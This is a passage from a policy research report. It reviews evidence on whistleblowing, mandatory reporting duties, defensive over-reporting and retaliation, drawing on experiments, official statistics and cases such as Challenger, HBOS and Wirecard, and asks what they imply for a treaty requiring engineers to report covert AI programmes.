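The observers in all three experiments had gone along with the questionable practice themselves, as most engineers in a covert programme would have. But the objector had only embarrassed the observers, whereas a report to a treaty body could lead to the engineers losing their jobs or being prosecuted. They might find that much harder to forgive, whatever they thought of the role of the colleague who made the report.

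### Reports made for safety's sake

More reports are useful only if somebody acts on them. In *Whistleblower Protection*, Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2018) studied what happens when people can report for their own benefit. Their experiment dealt with protection from dismissal and gave nobody a duty to report, but it is relevant to duties because a penalty for silence similarly tempts people to report to protect themselves.

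The 600 participants, nearly all of them students in Hamburg, played in groups of four over 30 rounds. An employer could break a rule and gain 50 points at the expense of a third person. An employee saw what the employer had done and decided whether to ask a prosecutor to investigate. The prosecutor saw only whether a report had arrived. An investigation always revealed whether the employer had broken the rule, and an employer who had done so paid a fine of 60 points. At the end of the round the employer could dismiss the employee, who would lose a wage of 40 points.

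Some employees were less productive and earned the employer less than a replacement would, so the employer had a reason to dismiss them whatever they reported. Employees had no protection in one version of the game, while in another any report, even a false one, protected the employee from dismissal. The table compares the two versions.

| | No protection | Any report protects |
|---|---|---|
| Less productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 76% | 97% |
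| More productive employees who reported real wrongdoing | 64% | 89% |
| Less productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 23% | 81% |
| More productive employees who reported when nothing was wrong | 14% | 38% |
| Reports that were true | 71% | 58% |
| Reports that the prosecutor investigated | 93% | 65% |

Protection led to more true reports but also many more false ones, so prosecutors investigated less. Employers broke the rule no less often. Those with less productive employees broke it about 40% of the time in both versions. Among those with more productive employees, the rate rose from about 40% to 56%, though this increase could be due to chance.

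The prosecutors' payoffs help explain their behaviour. Compared with ignoring a report, investigating it left a prosecutor 10 points better off if it was true and 20 points worse off if it was false. Investigating therefore raised a prosecutor's expected payoff only when more than two-thirds of reports were true. The share of true reports was 71% without protection, just above this threshold, and 58% with protection. Many prosecutors investigated anyway, and those who gave more money to a stranger in a separate game were more likely to do so.

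A treaty body would probably have a much lower threshold. If finding a covert programme were worth 20 times the cost of a wasted inspection, an inspection would be worthwhile even if only about one report in 20 were true. But if the treaty allowed only a few inspections a year, the body would have to choose between reports, and many weak reports could hide the important one.

Some of the false reports came from productive employees, even though employers hardly ever dismissed them if they kept quiet. Of the 44 participants who were at some point productive when their employer had done nothing wrong, 10 sent a false report every time this happened, and they were more averse to risk than the 16 who never did. Safety staff who face prosecution for silence might likewise report every odd test result, because reporting seems safer than making a judgement that could later prove wrong.

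Mechtenberg and colleagues found that the rate of false reports fell sharply, to 19% among less productive employees and 5% among more productive ones, when employees were protected only if an investigation confirmed the wrongdoing. True reports remained common. They do not recommend this rule as a policy. A real whistleblower might wait years for a court to confirm the wrongdoing, without protection in the meantime. An engineer who reported a covert programme would be in a worse position, because the government could refuse to let inspectors in, and a true report might then never be confirmed.

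### When the recipient gains from the wrongdoing

In the games described so far, the person who received a report had no part in the wrongdoing and did not profit from it. Schmolke and Utikal changed this in a second experiment with 364 participants. They enlarged the groups to seven and varied whether the player who could punish A had lost from the unequal split, gained from it, or been unaffected.

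Recipients who had gained deducted only about 8 points from A for the unequal split, slightly less than they deducted for the equal one. Unaffected recipients deducted 62 points, and recipients who had lost deducted 73. Players with information only partly anticipated this difference, expecting a recipient who had gained to deduct about 45 points.

Of the players who had lost from the split, 76% reported it when the recipient of the report had also lost, 44% when the recipient was unaffected, and 41% when the recipient had gained. The last two figures are too close to show clearly that players avoided recipients who had gained from the wrongdoing. However, the rules gave nobody a way to punish a reporter, so the worst such a recipient could do was ignore the report, whereas a manager in a covert programme could punish the person who made it.

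A recipient who responds weakly can also discourage people from reporting at all. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes a laboratory experiment in which punishment for misconduct was mild and hesitant, as it usually is in practice. Almost nobody used the internal reporting system, and misconduct was more frequent with it than without it, apparently because having a formal system weakened people's own motivation to follow the rules.

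Schmolke and Utikal did not include a command in their second experiment, so it can't show whether people would obey a duty to report to somebody who shares in the gains. A treaty could avoid that conflict of interest by requiring reports to go to an outside body, but the engineer would still have to believe that the body could act. Participants in these games knew that their message would arrive and what the recipient could do with it, because the experimenters had told them the rules.

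## Official records before and after reporting became a legal duty

Official records count reports from people who had jobs to lose, unlike the volunteers in laboratory studies. They show how many reports a regulator received, but not how many people knew something and kept quiet. Comparing the number of reports before and after a change in the law helps with this, but legislatures rarely change only one thing at a time, so the new duty may not explain all of the difference.

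### Who brings corporate fraud to light

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, worked out who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder lawsuits, which law firms file almost automatically when bad news lowers a share price. Keeping only US companies with at least $750 million in assets left 501. They then removed cases that judges had dismissed, cases that settled for less than $3 million, and several kinds of case that were not about fraud by a company's own managers. From the remaining 230, they dropped 14 in which the company seemed to have settled only to avoid bad publicity. None of the final 216 cases reached a verdict, and hardly any of the companies admitted wrongdoing, so some cases may have involved negligence or mistakes rather than fraud.

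For each case, the researchers read about 800 news articles to find the person or organization that first brought it to light. The press had not always credited the same one. In the Enron case, they identified the Texas edition of the Wall Street Journal rather than Sherron Watkins, the employee usually called the whistleblower.

Managers or directors revealed 64 of the frauds themselves. The table shows who exposed the other 152. The last column gives more weight to frauds that led to larger fines and settlements.

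| Who exposed the fraud | Cases | Share | Weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees | 26 | 17.1% | 16.8% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 22 | 14.5% | 13.9% |
| Financial analysts | 21 | 13.8% | 15.9% |
| Media | 20 | 13.2% | 23.5% |
| Industry regulators and other agencies | 20 | 13.2% | 9.3% |
| Outside auditors | 16 | 10.5% | 7.4% |
| SEC | 10 | 6.6% | 5.7% |
| Clients or competitors | 7 | 4.6% | 1.8% |
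| Shareholders | 5 | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| Law firms | 5 | 3.3% | 2.3% |

Auditors and the SEC, whom the law expects to catch this kind of fraud, together exposed 26 cases, the same number as employees. In 136 of the cases exposed from outside management, someone other than the auditor was the first to expose the fraud.

Auditors could be as willing as employees to report and still reveal fewer of the frauds in the sample. A large company has one audit firm and thousands of employees, so employees can produce many reports even if each one is unlikely to speak up. Managers who falsify accounts also take particular care to deceive the auditor. When an auditor persuades a company to correct its figures before publication, there is no scandal or lawsuit, so the case never enters the sample. The sample also omits frauds that nobody discovered.

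In at least eight of the study's cases that employees exposed, the source worked in finance or accounting, for example as a corporate controller, as a division's finance chief, or on merging the books of a newly acquired firm. Two more sources were engineers. The study lists none of the employees as an internal auditor or compliance officer, although such people may have helped uncover the 64 frauds that companies revealed themselves. Access to information seems to matter more than a mandate to look for fraud. Dyck and colleagues estimate that potential whistleblowers without inside access were about 15 percentage points less likely to expose a case, though the effect was no longer statistically significant once they gave more weight to the largest frauds.

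Auditors also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Of the 16 audit firms that exposed a fraud, half lost the client within about a year, and nearly all of these departures were the client's decision. The figure was about 15% among audit firms whose clients' frauds were exposed by some other outsider, and about 5% among all large companies. Dyck and colleagues found no significant gain in new clients to offset the losses.

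### How many reports auditors make under a legal duty

Section 10A, a US statute, can require audit firms to report a client's illegal acts to the SEC. The SEC received 29 such reports between the statute's start in 1996 and 15 May 2003, or about four a year, according to *Securities Exchange Act* (2003), a review by the US Government Accountability Office. By comparison, the SEC's enforcement division handled roughly 600 cases in a single year, and about 23% of them (some 140) involved accounting or auditing.

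The American accountants' institute explains the low number of reports by saying that companies usually fix a problem once the auditor raises it, which leaves the auditor with nothing to send to the SEC. If that is true, the duty works mainly as a threat, and a low count is a good sign. But the count would be just as low if auditors were persuading themselves that a client's weak response was good enough. The SEC alleged that this sometimes happened. By May 2003 it had brought seven actions against auditors for failing to report, which cover only the failures it discovered. Six had settled, five of them with suspensions of one to ten years.

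The SEC received only 29 reports, but most were worth reading, and it investigated them all. Ten investigations were still open when GAO wrote, eight had led to enforcement action, and the SEC had closed 11 without any. Some companies had stopped trading publicly and others had fixed the problem after talking to the SEC, so closure did not mean that the auditor was wrong.

South Africa's duty is designed differently, and auditors there file far more reports. Under the Auditing Profession Act, an auditor who has reason to believe that an organisation's managers have committed a serious unlawful act must report it without delay to the Independent Regulatory Board for Auditors (IRBA). The unlawful act must be fraudulent, likely to cause material financial loss, or a material breach of the managers' duty to the organisation. The auditor does not have to tell the managers until after sending this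 report. The auditor then discusses the matter with them and must send a second report within 30 days of the first, stating whether the unlawful act is continuing, has stopped or never happened. Failing to report is a crime.

IRBA received 109 first reports between January and March 2025, nearly four times as many as the SEC had received in more than seven years (IRBA 2025). The country had 3,429 registered auditors, so this was about one report for every 31 auditors. Of the 108 second reports, 75 described continuing irregularities, 27 described irregularities that had stopped, and six withdrew the suspicion. The auditors themselves therefore judged fewer than 6% of the suspicions to be groundless. No independent investigator had checked their judgement, and an auditor may be reluctant to admit a false alarm.

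The two countries' totals are not a fair test of the two designs, because the duties differ in scope. Section 10A covers companies with publicly traded securities, and a matter reaches the SEC only if it is material to the accounts. The South African duty covers schools, pension funds, charities and small firms, and most of the continuing irregularities were breaches of laws such as company and tax law. Many may have been far less serious than the frauds at Enron or WorldCom. Still, the South African figures show that a profession can routinely report its clients' managers to an outside body before confronting them, and that this need not produce many false alarms. Unlike safety engineers, though, these auditors do not work for the company whose managers they report.

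### A treaty that encourages auditors to report

The nearest parallel to an AI treaty may be the Anti-Bribery Convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose parties promise to punish companies that bribe foreign officials. Bribery, like a covert AI programme, is secret and often has the approval of senior people. Under the revised recommendation that accompanies the convention (OECD, 2021), countries should require outside auditors to report signs of bribery to a company's management, but need only consider requiring a report to the authorities.

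The OECD's 2014 foreign bribery report examined how 427 cases had come to light. About a third began when a company or individual confessed to the authorities. Of the companies that confessed, 31% had learned of the bribery through internal audits and 28% while examining a business they were buying or merging with. Internal audits may therefore have led to about a tenth of all the cases. But the companies decided whether to tell the authorities. Many others that learned of bribery from their auditors may have kept quiet, and the figures don't include those cases.

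Voluntary reports to the authorities exposed very little foreign bribery. According to OECD's *The Role of Whistleblowers and Whistleblower Protection* (2017), whistleblowers detected only five of the schemes that had led to sanctions, or 2%, and most of those whistleblowers had raised the alarm inside their own organisation. Weak enforcement was part of the problem. According to OECD's *The Detection of Foreign Bribery*, half of the convention's 43 parties had never concluded an enforcement action for foreign bribery, so employees there had little reason to expect a report to achieve anything.

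These figures suggest that the convention, which only encourages reporting, brought in very few reports from insiders over twenty years. They can't show the effect of a binding duty to report to the authorities, because the convention does not impose one. The drafters of an AI treaty could expect governments to prefer encouragement for the same reasons they preferred it in the convention.

### Incident reports in Danish aviation

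In Denmark, incident reporting in aviation rose sharply after parliament changed the law in 2001. Air traffic controllers had been reluctant to report incidents because they feared punishment and newspaper coverage. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, which draws on an article by Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at the Danish air traffic control company Naviair, describes the new system. Controllers and pilots must report incidents, and the law protects them against penalties, keeps their reports secret and makes it an offence to reveal them.

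By Nørbjerg's count, Naviair received 15 reports from controllers in the year before reporting became a legal duty, 20 in the first 24 hours afterward, and 980 in the first year.

Nobody seems to have published the share of these reports that were true, and that measure suits aviation poorly because a controller who reports two aircraft passing too close together has rarely made it up. The doubt is usually about whether anyone can learn from the event. There is some evidence that people did learn from these reports. In a paper for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, the Danish authorities wrote that early analysis had found many cases in which an aircraft or vehicle might have strayed onto a runway in use, and that the aviation authority and the companies had acted on them. The paper's figures cover the whole national system, where about 24% of reports came from air traffic control.

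The Danish law is an encouraging precedent for how quickly people can start to report, but a controller who reported a near miss was usually describing an honest mistake, often their own. The employer wanted to know about it, and nobody expected to go to prison. Immunity for the reporter therefore removed most of the harm that a report could do to anyone. In a covert AI programme, immunity for the engineer would still leave the engineer's managers exposed to any penalties the treaty imposed, which would give them a strong reason to stop the report.

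### Child sexual abuse in Western Australia

The clearest before-and-after study of a duty to report is about child protection. From January 2009, Western Australia required doctors, nurses, midwives, teachers and police officers to report suspected child sexual abuse to the state's child protection department. Unlike auditors, few of these people have oversight as their main job. *Impact of a new mandatory reporting law on reporting and identification of child sexual abuse* (Ben Mathews and colleagues, 2016) compared reports from these professions in the three years before the law with reports in the four years after it.

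| Yearly average | 2006–2008 | 2009–2012 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | 662 | 2,448 | 3.7 times |
| Investigated reports | 451 | 1,363 | 3.0 times |
| Investigations that confirmed abuse | 160 | 327 | 2.0 times |
| Confirmed cases as a share of all reports | 24% | 13% | |
| Confirmed cases as a share of investigations | 35% | 24% | |

The law's supporters and critics could both cite this table. After the law, twice as many investigations confirmed abuse each year, which suggests that professionals had previously failed to notice or report many real cases. But the average report became much less likely to lead to a confirmed case. Before the law, about one report in four did. After it, the state received about 1,790 more reports a year and confirmed abuse in about 170 more cases, or roughly one for every 11 extra reports.

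An unconfirmed report may still be true. Sexual abuse is hard to prove, and investigators may find too little evidence either way. In the first two years, the department also investigated a smaller proportion of reports because their number exceeded its capacity, but that proportion later recovered. Reporting levelled off from 2010, at about one report a year for every 210 children.

Whether the extra reports were worthwhile depends on how the harm of needless investigations compares with the harm of missed abuse. An investigation can frighten a family that has done nothing wrong and costs the department money, but failing to notice an abused child is much worse. A low share of sound reports can therefore be acceptable, as with a treaty body's inspections.

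The study is weak evidence about the effect of a duty in one respect, because it has no comparison group of similar professionals to whom the law did not apply. Public debate about the law may have made teachers and nurses more alert to abuse, and they would also have received instructions on how to report. Still, the size and timing of the rise make it hard to believe that the law had no effect. The suspects, however, were usually relatives or other people outside the reporter's workplace. A teacher who reported a pupil's stepfather, rather than the head teacher, could in most cases expect the school's support.

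### When fines produce too many reports

A duty can also produce so many reports that they stop being useful. People who fear punishment for silence may report weak or trivial suspicions to protect themselves, which is called defensive reporting. The economist Előd Takáts modelled this in *A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), a paper about banks and money laundering.

In the model, a bank watches its customers' transactions but can never be certain which are laundering. It can spend money examining them to get a better idea of how suspicious each one is, and then it decides which to report. The government agency that receives the reports can see which transactions the bank reported but not how strongly it suspected each one, and it uses the reports to decide what to investigate. The bank pays a fine if a transaction it did not report later turns out to be laundering.

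With no fine, the bank has no reason to report. A moderate fine makes it worth reporting the most suspicious transactions. As the fine grows, the bank starts to report transactions that it thinks are probably innocent, because even a small chance of the fine now costs more than the paperwork. If the fine is large enough, the bank reports everything. The agency then knows no more than if the bank had reported nothing, since a list of all transactions doesn't show which ones are suspicious. The bank also stops examining transactions, because it will report them whatever it finds.

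Suppose, using invented figures, that a bank handles 1,000 transactions. Ten have a 50% chance of being laundering, 90 have a 10% chance and 900 have a 1% chance, so about 23 are laundering in total. A report costs the bank $100, and the authorities discover one in ten unreported cases by other means. The bank reports a transaction if the expected fine for not reporting it (the chance that it is laundering, times 10%, times the fine) is more than $100. The last column assumes that the agency can investigate only ten reports and has to pick them at random.

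| Fine | Reports | Laundering among them | Share that are sound | Cases found in ten investigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 10 | 5 | 50% | 5 |
| $20,000 | 100 | 14 | 14% | 1.4 |
| $200,000 | 1,000 | 23 | 2.3% | 0.2 |

Under the largest fine, the bank reports every laundered transaction, but the agency has almost no chance of finding one among the reports. Takáts suggests lower fines, or a fee for each report. In this example, a fee of $3,900 per report, combined with a fine of $200,000, would make the bank go back to reporting only its ten most suspicious transactions. The fee makes the bank bear some of the burden that a weak report places on the agency, although charging people for obeying the law sounds perverse.

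Takáts found American data consistent with the model. Fines rose, banks filed more reports, and prosecutions for money laundering fell. Prosecutors' priorities also changed in those years, so excess reporting may not have caused the fall.

The number of suspicious activity reports sent to FinCEN, the US agency that collects them, has since grown enormously, reaching about 4.6 million in the 2023 fiscal year. Some of the growth came from extending the duty to more kinds of business and from software that flags unusual payments. *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), a survey of large banks by the Bank Policy Institute, an industry group that wants lighter rules, found that a median of about 4% of their reports led to a follow-up enquiry from law enforcement. Some of the rest were still useful, because investigators can search old reports when a name comes up in another case, but a report used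 this way is a record to consult later rather than a warning.

Real reports contain more information than the model assumes. A bank describes why it is suspicious, and an agency can use the description to rank the reports it receives. A treaty body could also ask for evidence that only an insider would have, such as records of a large training run. Ten thousand reports would be manageable if software or staff could quickly pick out the few that came with such records.

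Defensive reporting seems to be a slight problem among auditors. The SEC received too few reports to overwhelm it, and South African auditors withdrew very few of theirs. Defensive reporting seems to be most common where reporting carries little risk and silence may carry a lot, and an audit firm that reports its client may lose the client. An engineer in a covert programme would risk far more than that, so fear of a fine would be unlikely to make them report trivial things. But a treaty duty would presumably also bind safety staff at the many laboratories that obeyed the treaty, where reporting would be safe and easy. Their defensive reports would go to the same office as the single report from the covert programme, and could obscure it.

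### What changed along with the duty

The Danish and Western Australian laws each combined a duty to report with other measures, so the rise in reports can't be credited to the duty alone. Some records show these measures more or less separately, because the duty stayed the same while something else changed, or because protection was introduced without a duty.

Denmark offers two such comparisons. Before the 2001 law, controllers already had a duty to report any loss of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow, but they could face penalties for the incidents they reported. Nørbjerg counted 15 such reports in the year before the new system and between 40 and 50 in the year after it. Because the duty already existed, the increase must have come from the immunity, the secrecy, the publicity around the new system or a real rise in incidents. Under the duty alone,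 controllers had apparently left out most of the incidents they were required to report. The rest of the 980 reports concerned events that controllers had not previously reported at all, and for those the duty and the protection arrived together.

An earlier change went the other way. In 1997 the Danish aviation authority had to reveal the contents of incident reports under the country's freedom of information law. By 1998 the number of reports had fallen to half its 1996 level, according to slides by the Civil Aviation Administration, Denmark (2007). Airlines complained, and the accident investigators, who were public officials themselves, stopped giving the authority supplementary information. Nothing suggests that the duty to report had weakened, but people had learned that the authority could not keep their reports confidential.

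Much the same happened in the Netherlands after an incident in 1998, when a Delta Air Lines jet had to abandon its take-off in poor visibility because another aircraft was being towed across the runway. Prosecutors brought a case against three air traffic controllers. The court found them partly to blame but did not punish them. The journalist Julian Moxon reports that controllers then filed 50% fewer incident reports, and that the head of the Dutch air traffic control company said it was still suffering the effects. *What Is the Relationship*, a thesis based largely on interviews with people in aviation and the justice system, found that willingness to report had declined in some fields as prosecutors applied criminal law more forcefully, even though reporting had become mandatory in the meantime.

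In the United States, auditors began exposing a larger share of frauds even though their statutory duty to report, Section 10A, stayed the same and was in force for almost the whole period studied. Among the frauds that Dyck and colleagues examined, auditors exposed 7 of the 114 that ended before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002, or 6%, and 9 of the 38 that ended after it, or 24%. By then the accounting firm Arthur Andersen had collapsed after the Enron scandal, a new auditing standard required auditors to look harder for fraud, and the Act had made independent directors responsible for hiring and dismissing the auditor. The SEC had also begun to take action against auditors who failed to report, in October 2000. Section 10A reports became more frequent too, with six up to mid-December 1999 and 23 in the next three and a half years. Nine cases are not many, and Dyck and colleagues say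 that they can't tell the causes apart. But auditors had largely been able to ignore the duty, and it seems to have begun to matter once failing to report became risky and the client's managers could no longer dismiss them.

Sarbanes-Oxley gave ordinary employees protection against dismissal and a confidential route to the audit committee, but no general duty to report. Employees exposed 18% of the detected frauds before the Act and 13% after it. The later period includes only five employee cases, too few to show a real fall, but there is no sign of the increase that Congress wanted. One reason may be that protecting a person's current job does not help with promotion, ostracism or finding work elsewhere. Another is that job protection is useless if the company goes bankrupt once the fraud is known. Similarly, an AI company might well close a covert programme after an engineer exposed it,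 which would eliminate the engineer's job.

Financial rewards brought more employees forward than legal protection did. Under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the US government can receive 15% to 30% of what it recovers, so large rewards are most likely in industries that bill the government heavily. In health care, employees exposed 41% of the frauds that outsiders or employees brought to light, compared with 14% in other industries. The gap remained when Dyck and colleagues accounted for tighter regulation and flatter management. The prospect of a reward did not seem to attract weak cases, since a smaller proportion of lawsuits ended in dismissal or a small settlement in health care than elsewhere. The health care group contains only 17 cases, so the exact size of the gap means little. Still, health care employees had a reward and no general duty to report, and they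 came forward more often than employees anywhere else in the study.

Duties alone have a rather poor record. Danish controllers under-reported for years despite having a duty to report, and American auditors reported only a handful of clients. Western Australia comes closest to showing that a duty itself can work. Teachers and doctors there had less to fear from reporting, so a lack of protection was probably not what had kept most of them quiet. Where fear is the main obstacle, secrecy and immunity appear to increase reporting more than a duty does, at least when people trust them.

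A trusted recipient is the hardest factor to isolate, because every successful example already had one. The Danish authority wanted to learn from incidents, and Western Australia's child protection department wanted to find abused children. In both places, the government that imposed the duty also ran the office that received the reports, protected the people who sent them and had the power to act. A government hiding an AI programme would do none of this.

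## Cases in which the internal channel was closed or controlled by the wrongdoers

Surveys and official counts contain few reports from people whose superiors were the wrongdoers, and little information about how those people decided what to do. Individual cases give more detail, including how long someone kept trying to report internally and what the superiors did to stop the report from going further.

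### Three engineers and a board member

In March 1972 the Bay Area Rapid Transit District (BART), the public body building a new railway around San Francisco, fired three engineers who had warned about the railway's automatic train control. Unger reconstructed the case from more than 40 documents in *Max Blankenzee, Robert Bruder, and Holger Hjortsvang*. Hjortsvang and Blankenzee worked on the control system, and Bruder monitored the installation and testing of equipment, so spotting faults was at least partly their job. Under the engineers' code of ethics, they were also supposed to notify the proper authority of dangers to the public.

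Hjortsvang sent his superiors five memos, starting in April 1969. In one he predicted that the finished system would fail and stop a train every three and a half hours on average. His managers made no significant response, and Blankenzee's managers warned Blankenzee not to become a "troublemaker". In November 1971, the engineers confided in Daniel Helix, one of BART's 12 directors. According to Friedlander, Hjortsvang considered this a last-ditch attempt to get management's attention, and thought the worst outcome would be for Helix to go public.

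Helix told the press about the dispute. In February 1972 the board held a public meeting and backed the managers, by ten votes to two in most accounts. The managers then worked out who had spoken to Helix. About a week after the meeting, they told the three to resign or be fired, and dismissed them without written reasons when they refused to resign.

The internal channel was open all the way to the board, which had authority over the managers and heard the engineers' criticisms from an outside consultant. It failed because most directors believed the managers and their contractors. The engineers also had no control over what Helix did with their information.

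On 2 October 1972, three weeks after BART began carrying passengers, a train overran the station at Fremont because the control system failed, and several people were injured. An investigation by the state legislature and a panel of distinguished engineers both broadly confirmed the three men's concerns. Legislators had acted on a report from Bruder's professional society, but their own report did not mention the three men. The society could not get BART's top managers to meet it about the dismissals.

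The three engineers sued for $885,000. The IEEE, a large professional body for electrical engineers, asked the court to rule that an engineer's contract includes an implied promise to protect public safety, and that an employer who fires an engineer for keeping that promise breaks the contract. Such a ruling would have let engineers enforce this duty against their employers, which their code could not do. But the engineers settled for a reported $75,000 soon after the IEEE filed its brief in January 1975, and the court never ruled on the IEEE's argument.

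They settled partly because they were short of money and partly because they had falsely told management that they were not behind Helix's intervention. An employer may also ask other people who report in secret whether they were responsible. Refusing to answer looks like a confession, and lying can damage a later legal claim. A treaty that offered anonymity to safety staff would need to set out in advance what they could say when their managers asked.

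### Roger Boisjoly before and after the Challenger launch

Roger Boisjoly was an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for NASA's space shuttle. His work included inspecting used boosters and presenting his findings at the reviews that cleared the next flight for launch. In January 1985, after the coldest launch up to then, he found two joints where hot gas had leaked past the first of the two rubber seals, called O-rings. In *Pre-Disaster Background*, Boisjoly recounts that he blamed the cold and that NASA's managers insisted he soften this for the higher review boards.

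Thiokol's engineers then tested how cold affects the seals. They squeezed an O-ring between two plates and pulled the plates slightly apart, as happens in a booster joint at ignition. At 38°C the seal stayed in contact with both plates. It lost contact for 2.4 seconds at 24°C and for more than ten minutes at 10°C, both longer than the dangerous part of ignition, which lasted about 0.6 seconds. Thiokol's managers considered the March results too sensitive to release, and NASA did not see them until July.

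On 31 July, Boisjoly wrote to the company's vice president of engineering that a failed joint could cause "a catastrophe of the highest order". His boss agreed with the memo but stamped it as private to the company. In October, Thiokol sent him to a conference to ask outside experts for help, but NASA gave instructions to talk about improving the joints and not about the urgency of fixing them.

On the evening of 27 January 1986, Thiokol's engineers advised NASA by telephone not to launch below 12°C. The seals were forecast to be at about −2°C the next morning. Boisjoly describes what followed in *Telecon Meeting*. One NASA manager said he was appalled by the advice but would not launch over the contractor's objection. Thiokol's managers asked for a break, during which the general manager told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat.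 Four executives voted without the engineers and told NASA to go ahead. The next day, the shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

The engineers' objection could have stopped the launch only as long as their managers were willing to pass it on to NASA. NASA asked for the company's position, which four executives could change in one short meeting.

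None of the engineers went to anyone else that night. In *Professional Responsibility and Conduct*, Boisjoly quotes a NASA engineer who had also objected: "You don't override your chain of command." Boisjoly also quotes the code of the aerospace engineers' institute, which requires members to tell their employer or client what harm to expect if their judgment is overruled. He and his colleagues had met this duty in full, but the launch went ahead.

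About three weeks after the launch, and some 13 months after he first found the damage, Boisjoly answered a question from a member of the presidential commission on the disaster by handing over a packet of his memos. The company's lawyers had advised the engineers to answer only yes or no and to volunteer nothing. He had never sent the memos to an outside authority on his own initiative. An official question may make disclosure easier, because the employee no longer has to decide whether to start a dispute, and staying silent means actively hiding something.

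Thiokol did not fire Boisjoly. He says in *Post-Disaster Treatment* that the company called him the coordinator of the seal redesign while a senior executive secretly ordered that he be kept away from NASA. The same executive rebuked him for exposing the company's problems in public, and some colleagues thought his testimony was hurting the company. When the commission learned how Thiokol was treating the engineers who had testified, it published their testimony, and angry senators put pressure on the company. Thiokol then restored his contact with NASA, but he considered this superficial and stopped work in July 1986. By January 1987 he was on long-term disability pay, at 60% of his salary.

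This is Boisjoly's own account, and his former managers would no doubt dispute parts of it. If he is right about how the company isolated him, even a powerful outside body that wanted his evidence was better able to protect his job title than his actual work.

### The head of risk at HBOS

Paul Moore became head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS in 2002. The Financial Services Authority (FSA), then the regulator, had to approve whoever held the post. In a memorandum to Parliament's Treasury Committee, reprinted in van Deventer's *A Case Study in Risk Management Failure* (2009), Moore says that his role required him to challenge poor controls and that the FSA could have disciplined him for failing to. He also ran the bank's whistleblowing arrangements, so he could not realistically use them to report his own case.

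Moore's department reviewed sales at the Halifax, the bank's retail arm, and concluded that the sales culture was out of control. He reported this to his boss, the chief financial officer, and to the audit committee and the full board. According to the memorandum, the board minutes left out his warning about sales growth. He had submitted the full version of a critical report, but it was missing from the audit committee's papers, and the chief financial officer reprimanded him for circulating it himself. He received another reprimand for suggesting that a person in his role should report directly to the non-executive directors.

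Not everybody obstructed Moore. The chairman of the audit committee thanked him for the full report and said he now understood how serious the issues were. Moore also quotes the FSA as saying on 26 November 2004 that it was "quite comfortable to rely on" his department.

At about that time the chief executive, Sir James Crosby, dismissed him. The Herald dates the dismissal to November 2004, while the official inquiry into the bank's collapse says Moore left in December. Moore sued under the whistleblowing law, and HBOS settled in mid-2005, paying substantial damages and imposing a gagging order. He broke the order after the bank had to be rescued in the financial crisis. The committee published his memorandum in February 2009, more than four years after his dismissal, and Crosby resigned as deputy chairman of the FSA that month.

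The reason for Moore's dismissal is still disputed. The accounting firm KPMG examined it in April 2005 and did not support Moore's claim, according to *FSA deputy chairman resigns over HBOS risk whistleblower*, a 2009 news report. Moore objects that KPMG was the bank's own auditor and did not interview key witnesses. The Independent's *FSA was concerned about HBOS for years* reports that the FSA rejected his allegation in 2009 despite its own repeated concerns about the bank's controls. The FSA also had an awkward connection to Crosby, who was one of its non-executive directors when he dismissed Moore.

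*The failure of HBOS plc* (FCA and PRA, 2015), the official inquiry report, supports part of Moore's account. By the end of 2005 the bank had lost its three most senior and qualified risk staff. Three people without a background in risk then held the top risk job in three years, which the report says inevitably weakened the risk department's influence. But the worst problems it describes were in corporate lending, particularly on commercial property, while Moore's best-documented warnings were about retail sales. He seems to have been right that the bank resisted challenge, but it is less clear that he was right about where it would lose money.

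Moore's case is worrying for a treaty because he lost his job despite having so much in his favour. An outside regulator had approved him for the post, dealt with his department regularly and praised its work. He had access to the board, and the law gave him a claim worth a substantial settlement. But the settlement bought his silence during the years when a warning might have been most useful.

### Fake customers at Wirecard

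The German payments company Wirecard, by contrast, investigated a report but then let a senior executive take over the investigation. Pav Gill became Wirecard's head of legal for the Asia-Pacific region in 2017. In 2018 he and a compliance lawyer, Daniel Steinhoff, dealt with allegations that finance staff in Singapore were forging documents. The company hired an outside law firm, Rajah & Tann, which began work in May, and Steinhoff authorised the copying of a finance manager's emails.

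According to the NZ Herald, investigators quickly discovered that Wirecard staff were faking contracts and invoices, and emails contained evidence that customers were fake too. Wirecard's leaders took no action against the suspects. Instead, Jan Marsalek, the chief operating officer responsible for the Asian business, took control of the inquiry. Sally McDow says much the same happened in her case.

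According to Singapore Management University (2023), Wirecard asked Gill to attend a presentation in Jakarta. He refused because he had already received a death threat, and one of the executives he had implicated had boasted that his wife's family had connections with drug lords. Days later, in September 2018, Wirecard told him to resign or be fired.

After he left, his mother contacted journalists, and documents from the inquiry reached the *Financial Times*. The newspaper first reported on them at the end of January 2019, about eight months after the law firm had started work. Wirecard's shares fell 35%, and the company then told investors about the investigation, according to FinTech Futures' *Wirecard reveals investigation into accounting allegations*. In its preliminary report, the law firm had found evidence of "serious offences of forgery and/or of falsification of accounts".

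The German financial regulator treated the reports as possible market manipulation. It temporarily banned investors from betting against Wirecard's shares and filed a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. The company survived for more than another year. It became insolvent in June 2020, after admitting that 1.9 billion euros on its books probably did not exist, and Marsalek fled.

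Gill's report succeeded because he and Steinhoff had secured evidence before Marsalek took over. Gill told the NZ Herald that nothing would have happened without Steinhoff's permission to copy the emails. Both men had legitimate authority, but an ordinary employee who copied the emails alone could have gone to prison. Safety staff in a covert programme might have similar access for a while, but if the programme was a state secret, keeping copies would be a serious crime.

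### A Soviet chemist whose job was concealment

Vil Mirzayanov's case is the closest to the situation an AI treaty would have to deal with, because he worked for a state that was hiding a weapons programme from other states. He was a chemist at the Moscow institute that developed Soviet chemical weapons. In the late 1980s he ran its department for countering foreign technical intelligence, which checked whether air and waste water around weapons plants contained traces that a foreign spy could detect.

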